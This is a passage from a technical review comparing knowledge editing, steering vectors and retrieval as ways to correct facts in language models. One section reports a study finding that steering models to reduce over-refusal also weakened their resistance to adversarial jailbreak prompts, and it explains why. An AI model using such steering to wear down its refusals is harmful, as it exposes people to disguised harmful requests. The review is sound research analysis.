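*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the arrangement of a model's internal representations of entities. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial world of linked facts. If two siblings share a parent, for example, changing one sibling's parent should change the other's too. Because they had designed every link, they knew which other answers an edit should affect.

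Nishi and colleagues report that editing a model also distorted its representations of entities the edits did not target. Before editing, these representations formed a regular structure, which the model used to infer facts absent from its training. The distortion broke up this structure, and the model did worse at both recall and reasoning. The degree of this "shattering" predicted the loss of accuracy. The researchers found the same effect in Llama 3 and in Mamba, which has a different design.

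This account is more direct than one based on *R* because it concerns the relations between entities, on which the model's inferences depend. It also suggests that an edit can do harm even when the new fact is true. A model edited to name Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist may still hold many linked facts that fit Ilya Sutskever, because the edit changes only one fact.

### Reasoning

Ren and colleagues measured how editing affects reasoning, using a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, though none of the edits concerned mathematics.

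| Number of edits | ROME | MEND | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 0.0% | 53.9% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.1% |

Results on three broader tests, including graduate-level science questions, followed the same pattern. So AlphaEdit can insert 100 facts without noticeably weakening a model's reasoning, at least on these tests.

But preserving the reasoning did not make the edits work well. AlphaEdit's efficacy on this model after a sequence of ZsRE edits was only 46%. The model often began with the new answer and then abandoned it while reasoning. In one case, the researchers had edited it to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. Its reasoning opened with "Dagobert?", then described Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and concluded that his father was Clovis I. Eteocles is a figure from Greek myth, so this answer was false, and it matched neither the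 original fact nor the edit.

In another case, the edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model's output combined the edit with stored information, giving Hornax as the star's name and Hercules as the constellation. The constellation was correct, but the star's name was invented. When the model was asked about Kanye West's child, its answer discussed a film role he never played.

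These edits deliberately introduced false facts, and a model might be less likely to revert to its old answer after a true correction. When a fact is outdated, however, most of what the model has stored supports the old answer, which can reappear at many points in a long chain of reasoning.

### Behaviour close to the target

Steering raises a similar problem in a different form. A vector that changes one kind of behaviour may also change behaviour that resembles it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of whether steering changes only its target into three parts:

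- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps a closely related behaviour that it ought to keep.
- **Robust specificity:** the model keeps that related behaviour even when the input is unusual or someone has written it to mislead.

The result for each part is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's. The tests covered five ways of finding a vector on four models with about 2 to 8 billion weights, using two targets.

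The first goal was to make models stop contradicting a supplied document. Each question came with a passage that the researchers had altered to disagree with what the model learned in training, and the steered model was supposed to give the passage's answer. To test control specificity, they removed the passage and checked whether the model still answered correctly from its weights. To test robust specificity, they supplied a distracting passage that the model was supposed to ignore.

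Steering made the models follow the altered passages more often, while their fluency, scores on general tests and quality of answers without a passage stayed about the same. But the models also made more mistakes when given irrelevant or misleading passages. The vectors seem to have increased the models' reliance on any text in the prompt, whether or not it answered the question. This is a problem for retrieval, which often returns unhelpful passages.

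The second target was over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it looks dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. On one set of such requests, steering increased the share answered by 4–10 percentage points in the two larger models and by 9–32 points in the two smaller ones. General knowledge, school mathematics and fluency did not decline significantly, except with one method on Qwen2.5 7B, which cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 62% to about 33%. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, although the refusal rate fell significantly, by 7–10 points, in four of the 20 combinations of model and method.

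The steered models were consistently less safe than the unsteered ones under adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. This held for all four models and for both simple and more elaborate ways of finding the vector. Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the disguised ones.

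They had tried to prevent this. For most of the methods, they added training examples of the behaviour to preserve. One method instead removes from the target direction *t* whatever it shares with the direction *c* of the behaviour to preserve:

*t*′ = *t* − (*t* · *c* / *c* · *c*) *c*

For example, if *t* is (1, 1) and *c* is (0, 1), then *t*′ is (1, 0). This method often reduced the loss of safety but did not remove it. The formula can protect only a direction that the researchers have measured, and they measured it on ordinary requests.

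The two experiments show that a vector can pass the usual checks and still have a serious side effect. They do not show that a truth vector makes a model less safe, because neither experiment tried to correct false facts. Most steering studies check only fluency or general test scores, and several of those Goyal and Daumé surveyed check neither.

### Steering every answer or only some

An always-on vector also pushes answers that need no correction. Wang and colleagues put this push at 0.394 of what faulty reasoning receives. Its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and each wrong answer receives one unit of push, the wrong answers receive 20 units in total and the right ones receive about 31.5 (80 × 0.394). At this ratio, more than half of the push goes to right answers once accuracy exceeds about 72%.

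A right answer may withstand a shift that would change an uncertain one, so the size of the shift doesn't by itself measure the damage. But the calculation suggests that always-on steering becomes less attractive as models improve, because a better model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that steering could make wrong.

A gate can reduce this waste. DynaSteer, which steers only when the model is uncertain, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

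*H* = −Σ *P*(*w*) log *P*(*w*)

The sum is over every token *w* in the vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, two tokens with a probability of 50% each give an entropy of 1, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08.

Wang and colleagues tested where a correction might still succeed by having a model continue from different points in reasoning that had gone wrong. They counted a point as recoverable if at least one of several continuations reached the right answer. The recovery rate rose to 58.3% at points of high uncertainty but never exceeded 12.3% at points of low uncertainty. In the first fifth of the reasoning, 62.9% of the points were recoverable, compared with 24.9% in the last fifth. As the text grows, the model bases each new step on more of its own mistakes.

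According to Wang and colleagues' description of the test, these figures reflect what repeated sampling can recover. They don't measure how often steering succeeds, so they are separate from DynaSteer's accuracy gains. They support a gate that acts early and at uncertain points, because the model can still reach the right answer there.

Such a gate requires extra computation to rewrite sentences, and it does not correct confident errors. Missing those errors may matter little in mathematics, where few low-uncertainty points were recoverable, but it could matter more for factual questions, given the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

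Whether steering needs a gate also depends on how strong the steering is. Without its gate, FineSteer badly lowered a model's mathematics scores, but most of the ungated vectors that Goyal and Daumé tested changed such scores by only a few points. This may be because they chose each vector's strength to balance the target against the behaviour they wanted to keep. A developer can limit side effects by steering gently, rarely, or both, but each also limits how many errors the vector can correct.

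### Undoing an edit

A developer can stop steering by switching the vector off, but needs a copy of the old weights to undo a weight edit exactly. Without that copy, the developer can try a second edit with the original answer as its target.

In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this approach on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with facts from CounterFact. They compared each model before the edit, after the edit and after the reversal. They count an edit as reversible to the extent that the model's original behaviour returns, even if the weights do not return to their old values. This behaviour includes the model's answers to the edited question, to paraphrases and to questions about similar subjects. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well and rises sharply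 when an edit has broken the model.

In most cases, neither the edit nor the reversal changed perplexity much. ROME occasionally caused a collapse, while MEMIT never did. Caddeo and colleagues conclude that weight edits can be both stable and reversible.

ROME's formula helps explain why a reversal can work. The key *k*∗ comes from the part of the model before the edited matrix, so the first edit does not alter it. If the second edit asks for a value *v*ᵦ, the value from the first edit cancels out, and the matrix becomes

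*W*″ = *W* + (*v*ᵦ − *Wk*∗)*u*ᵀ, with *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*∗ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The result is the same as editing the original model once, to *v*ᵦ. If *v*ᵦ equals the layer's original output, *Wk*∗, the two edits cancel out. In the two-dimensional example, the original output for the edited key was (1, 1). If the reversal produced (1.2, 1) instead, the common key's output would still be off by 0.04, compared with 0.4 after the first edit.

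In practice, *v*ᵦ comes from a search for a value that makes the old answer likely, so it may differ from the original output and may even make the old answer more likely than it was in the original model. Caddeo and colleagues similarly found that editing often improved performance over the original model, which they interpret as a sign that edits can reinforce a fact. For MEMIT, the cancellation is only approximate because it changes several layers, and each change alters the keys that later layers receive.

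These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Ren and colleagues, because the two studies tested different situations. Caddeo and colleagues made one edit and one reversal at a time, on two older models. Ren and colleagues also found that ROME and MEMIT worked for about 80% of single edits to Llama 3.1, and the collapse came later in the sequence of edits. But when they compared exact wording, they found large changes after just one edit. Perplexity could miss such changes, since a model can still predict ordinary text well while answering particular questions differently.

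Reversing one edit from the middle of a long sequence would be harder. A developer could save each change to the weights and subtract it later, but the algorithm computes the edits that follow with that change in place, so subtracting it would also shift the outputs those edits produce. Once a sequence of edits has made the model collapse, the reliable remedy is to reload weights saved before the damage.

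## What happens when the two methods are combined with each other and with retrieval?

A model can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the right text. If a model's weights encode Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and a retrieved page lists Jakub Pachocki, the model may give either name. The retrieved page can also be wrong. A model that follows an article from 2023 will name Sutskever, so Huang distinguishes answers that are faithful to a passage from answers that are true. Researchers have begun to combine retrieved text with weight edits and steering, partly to control when a model relies on the text.

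### When the prompt and the weights disagree

Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow their training or a passage that contradicts it. In a 2021 study, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 study they accepted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the researchers wrote the passages. The 2021 study swapped one name in an existing text, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original name, whereas the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false claim.

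Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and placed one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and were then shown the same sentence with the words "New source disagrees", the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this second test, Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer for 84.6% of the least popular third of the subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular third.

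Some of the near-perfect rates probably involve no conflict, because the test included questions regardless of how the model had answered them without the sentence. The words "New source disagrees" may also have made the models less likely to accept the source, so having committed to an answer may not explain the whole drop.

Open models are less predictable. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 of them prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to keep the memorised answer more often, but the prompt's wording could matter far more than size. Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed one model's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

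Even irrelevant text changed how often answers followed the false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between that statement and the question, the share of answers that followed it rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, but fell by up to 39 percentage points in some newer models. Developers who add retrieval to a model therefore can't assume that its answers will consistently follow either the prompt or the information stored in its weights.

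### Stubborn facts and DeCK

In-context editing depends on the model accepting what the prompt states. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a version called IKE, which shows the model worked examples before stating the new fact. When told to assume that Jack Ma was Tesla's chief executive, a model correctly inferred that the company's chief executive was a Chinese citizen. But when told to assume that Hoshino Gen had created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity*, it replied that the creator was Vince McMahon, "not Hoshino Gen".

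Bi and colleagues use the term "stubborn knowledge" for facts that such prompts fail to override. They found that the new answer often scores only slightly lower than the old one. In one example, the prompt says that the official language of France is English. The table shows the scores Llama 2 7B gave the two answers, before the software converted them into probabilities.

| Answer | Score without the new fact | Score with the new fact in the prompt |
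|---|---|---|
| French | 19.266 | 17.578 |
| English | 12.211 | 17.062 |

The prompt reduced French's lead from 7.055 to 0.516, but French still came first. Their remedy, DeCK, compares the two sets of predictions and favours words that became more likely when the prompt included the new fact. For each candidate word *w*, it computes

log P_edit(*w*) − γ log P_orig(*w*)

where P_edit is the probability with the new fact in the prompt, P_orig is the probability without it, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With their value for γ of 0.2, the difference between English and French becomes

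(17.062 − 17.578) − 0.2 × (12.211 − 19.266) = 0.895

so English now wins. This leaves out an additional step that raises the scores of words related to the edit. DeCK also discards any word with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, since the subtraction could otherwise promote a nonsensical word that was merely less unlikely than before.

The next table shows accuracy on the hardest version of MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning from deliberately altered facts.

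| Model | ROME | IKE | IKE with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7% | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.2% | 55.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.7% | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 15.6% | 19.2% |

The 219% gain the paper reports for Llama 3 is a relative increase, from 14.3% to 45.7%. On Mistral, ROME did better than either form of in-context editing, so editing a model's weights can sometimes work better than adding text to its prompt.

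In these tests, the researchers gave the model the relevant facts directly. When the system had to find them among all the edits, IKE's accuracy on the main MQuAKE set fell from 85.4% to 20.7% for Llama 2 7B, and DeCK raised it only to 22.4%. Finding the right facts was evidently a bigger problem than getting the model to use them.

DeCK also depends on a good choice of γ. With γ at 0.5 instead of 0.2, Llama 2 13B scored 48.5% on the main set, worse than its 63.8% without DeCK. Running two sequences side by side makes generation about 1.6 times slower. Because the formula favors whatever the prompt adds, it can also strengthen a false statement as easily as a true one.

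### TASK memory

Zhao and Wu combine text, a weight edit and steering in a system called TASK. They designed it for software agents that store notes about earlier events and retrieve them later. Their study, a preprint from November 2026, measures three errors that occur even when the stored notes are correct:

- **Ignoring the note:** the model gives the old fact from its weights.
- **Misattribution:** the model applies the note to the wrong subject. With a note about Pachocki in the prompt, for example, it might also name him as chief scientist of another company.
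- **Version confusion:** the store holds both an old and a revised note, and the model gives the old answer. This happened in 53% of Qwen3 8B's answers about revised facts.

Zhao and Wu classify all three as hallucinations. A model that ignores a note contradicts a supplied document, but its answer may be true, because most of the notes in their tests contain deliberately false facts.

The table shows how often the first two errors occurred on CounterFact. The figures for ignored notes cover questions that the model answered with the old fact when it had no note. The figures for misattribution cover questions about other subjects that the model answered correctly when it had no note.

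| Model | Ignored: text → text and steering | Misattributed: text | Misattributed: text and weight edit | Misattributed: text and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 9.3% → 0.5% | 24.3% | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% → 0.0% | 20.2% | 49.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.9% → 0.0% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6% → 0.4% | 9.3% | 19.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% → 1.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% | 7.4% |

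Combining the note with a weight edit made misattribution more common than using the note alone in four of the five models. This may be because the note already makes the new answer likely for similar subjects, so even a weak effect from the edit is enough to make the model give that answer.

#### How the parts work together

The text contains the fact. The weight edit resembles ROME's, but the software stores it as a separate patch and loads it only when needed. The software also uses the edit's key to judge whether a question concerns the note. For each token in the question, it computes what fraction of a ROME edit at the note's key would reach the token's key, and *r* is the highest of these fractions. In the two-dimensional example, *r* is 0.86 for the rephrased question, 0.8 for the rare key and 0.2 for the common key. TASK sets the threshold halfway between the lowest *r* for prompts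 about the note and the highest *r* for prompts about other subjects. In the example, the threshold would be 0.83, which admits the rephrased question and excludes the other two keys.

Each note also has two steering vectors. If *g* is 1 when *r* reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, the model continues from

*h* + *gv*⁺ + (1 − *g*)*v*⁻

Zhao and Wu train *v*⁺ to make the model give the note's answer to questions about the note's subject. They train *v*⁻ on questions about other subjects, with the note still in the prompt, to make the model answer as if the note were absent. In normal use, when a question matches the address, the system retrieves the note, the patch and *v*⁺ together.

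The vectors only control how the model uses the note and hold no facts themselves.

#### What each part contributes

To test the parts separately, Zhao and Wu left the note in Qwen3 8B's prompt for every question, including those about other subjects. The composite score below is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the original question, accuracy on rephrased questions, and locality, so it is low if any of the three is low. Misattribution here is measured on all questions about other subjects, including those the model could not answer without the note.

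| What the model receives | Rephrased questions correct | Misattribution | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.2% | 39.2% | 0.811 |
| Text and an ungated vector | 88.2% | 43.5% | 0.780 |
| Steering only | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.014 |
| Weight edit only | 79.7% | 2.8% | 0.893 |
| Text and weight edit | 96.8% | 52.7% | 0.745 |
| Text and steering | 96.7% | 7.5% | 0.919 |
| All three | 97.3% | 16.3% | 0.867 |

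The ungated vector, which always pushes the model to rely on the prompt, did worse than text alone. Without the weight edit, the pair of vectors reduced misattribution from 39.2% to 7.5%. Adding the edit raised it to 16.3%, so for single facts the edit is useful mainly for locating the relevant fact.

The weight edit alone, however, had a higher composite score than text alone, and even than all three parts together. The test put text at a disadvantage by including the note with unrelated questions, which good retrieval would avoid.

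Another experiment tested this with a library of 300 notes. Keyword retrieval scored 0.782. Showing only the notes that passed the address check raised the score to 0.898, and adding steering raised it to 0.950. About 70% of the improvement came from keeping irrelevant notes out of the prompt. With 3,000 notes, keyword retrieval fell to 0.731, while the address check and steering together scored 0.926.

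Editing the weights helped with multi-step questions. On MQuAKE, adding the edit and *v*⁺ to the text raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 69.0% to 76.5%. Steering did not contribute to this gain, since the text and the edit scored 76.8% without it. The edit alone scored only 5.5%. Zhao and Wu had to leave out *v*⁻ because it suppresses notes about the subjects of later steps. Those subjects do not appear in the question, so the address check treats the notes as irrelevant.

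When a fact is revised and both the old and new notes stay active, their *v*⁺ vectors can push the model towards different answers. In Llama 3.1, adding steering in this situation lowered accuracy on revised facts from 70.0% to 41.3%. TASK therefore prompts the model to judge whether a new note replaces an old one and, if so, retires the old text, patch and vectors together. This reduced outdated answers from 48% to zero in Llama 3.1 and from 55% to 10% in Qwen3 8B, which failed to recognise 14% of the updates.

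#### How far the results reach

Zhao and Wu registered their main comparisons in advance and ran each test set once, so they are less likely to have selected favourable results. Text with steering significantly outperformed three other steering methods, including CAST, in nine of ten model-dataset combinations. The exception was Gemma 3 27B on ZsRE, where IKE beat TASK by almost ten points.

The evidence comes from a single preprint and concerns how models use supplied notes. It does not show that TASK reduces false statements when the store holds no relevant note. A system that makes a model follow its notes more reliably will also make it follow incorrect notes.

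The benefits were smaller for long conversations, where the notes contain facts in free form. Qwen3 8B answered 34.2% of questions about past conversations correctly with TASK, compared with 32.8% using the same retrieval without steering. With the full conversation in the prompt, it answered 60.3% correctly, though the prompt was about 65 times as long.

Training the vectors for one note takes about 25 seconds and computing the edit takes about four, so 3,000 notes need about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Most of the training may be unnecessary, since the average of all 300 pairs of vectors, with each note keeping its own address, scored 0.909.

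### Direct comparisons of steering and weight editing

Two other studies test both methods on the same questions, but compare them instead of combining them. *SAKE* (2025) compares its activation edits with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. ROME makes one edit at a time to a fresh copy of the model, whereas MEMIT applies all its edits at once, which is harder.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) first examined which parts of a model contribute differently when an edit succeeds. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, whether the edit used ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or in-context editing. Their steering method, MEGA, intervenes in those layers. Like SAKE, it learns to map activations for the old fact onto those for the new one, and it uses a gate to avoid affecting other questions.

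The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on 120 CounterFact edits. The last two columns show whether the model keeps the new answer when the prompt casts doubt on it.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Doubt, test 1 | Doubt, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 81% | 91% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 83% | 94% | 12% | 54% |
| In-context editing (IKE) | 100% | 89% | 34% | 0% | 5% |
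| MEGA | 99% | 91% | 89% | 100% | 97% |

MEGA averaged 95% and MEMIT 69%, but nearly all of the difference comes from the doubt tests. On the other three measures, MEGA averaged 93% and MEMIT 92%. On a second set of 120 edits, which tests aliases, reasoning and other facts about the subject, ROME averaged 50% and MEGA 42%. Cao and colleagues chose MEGA's layers separately for different models and datasets, which may favour it.

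Both studies test changes that the researchers requested, not errors that the models made on their own. No published study appears to compare a general truth vector with weight edits on the same naturally occurring hallucinations.

### Writing a steering vector into the weights

Steering and weight editing can also be combined by using a steering vector to decide how to change the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) gives a formula for this. For one component of the model with the matrix *W* and the steering vector *v*, the change is

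Δ*W* = *c* *v̂k̂*ᵀ

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one and *k̂* is *W*ᵀ*v* scaled the same way. The number *c* depends on how closely the component's average output lines up with *v*, and it is zero when the alignment is weak. The change has rank one, like ROME's. For an input *x*, it pushes the output along *v̂* by *c*(*k̂* · *x*), so the strength varies with the input, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount each time.

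*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CASAL, that instead trains part of one layer to reproduce the effect of steering. The model learns to answer questions it can answer correctly and abstain from the rest. The paper reports about 30–40% fewer hallucinations on several sets of short questions. However, the developer has to restore the old weights to turn the steering off.

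### Choosing where to put a correction

*Controlled knowledge updating in memory-enabled AI agents* (Chavira Juárez, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should make the least invasive change that suffices. Uncertain or temporary information would stay in the prompt, facts about one user would go into an external memory, and steering would adjust behaviour. A stable correction that applies to everyone could go into a shared database or, after stricter checks, into the model's weights. The agent would also record the source of each change and be able to reverse it.

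Under this scheme, an unconfirmed report that OpenAI had replaced its chief scientist would stay in the prompt, while a confirmed appointment could update the shared database. The article is a perspective piece without experiments, so it does not show that an agent would choose well. TASK partly supports dividing the work, because text supplied the facts, steering controlled their use, and the weight change helped mainly with reasoning from them.

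Combining many corrections can cause interference. Ostermann and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether steering interventions combine well. In one of Zhao and Wu's tests, applying the paired vectors for all stored facts at once lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

The table compares the practical demands of the main options. The last column names a study and gives the largest model tested in it, though researchers may have tested larger models in other studies.

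| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra cost per answer | Removal | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, with or without retrieval | Text input only | Collect correct text | Longer prompt and, for retrieval, a search | Delete the text | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sizes undisclosed (Jeripity Venkata) |
| In-context editing with DeCK | Scores for candidate words | Supply the fact and choose γ | About 1.6 times the usual delay | Delete the text and switch DeCK off | 13B (Bi and colleagues) |
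| Weight edit, such as ROME | Weights | Supply each right answer and compute the change | None | Restore saved weights or try a reversing edit | 27B (Zhao and Wu) |
| General truth vector, such as ITI's | Activations | Collect true and false answers | Almost none | Switch the vector off | 9B (Simhi and colleagues) |
| TASK | Weights and activations | Write a note and spend about 29 seconds computing its edit and vectors | Longer prompt, a search and a partial extra run of the model | Delete the note, patch and vectors | 27B (Zhao and Wu) |
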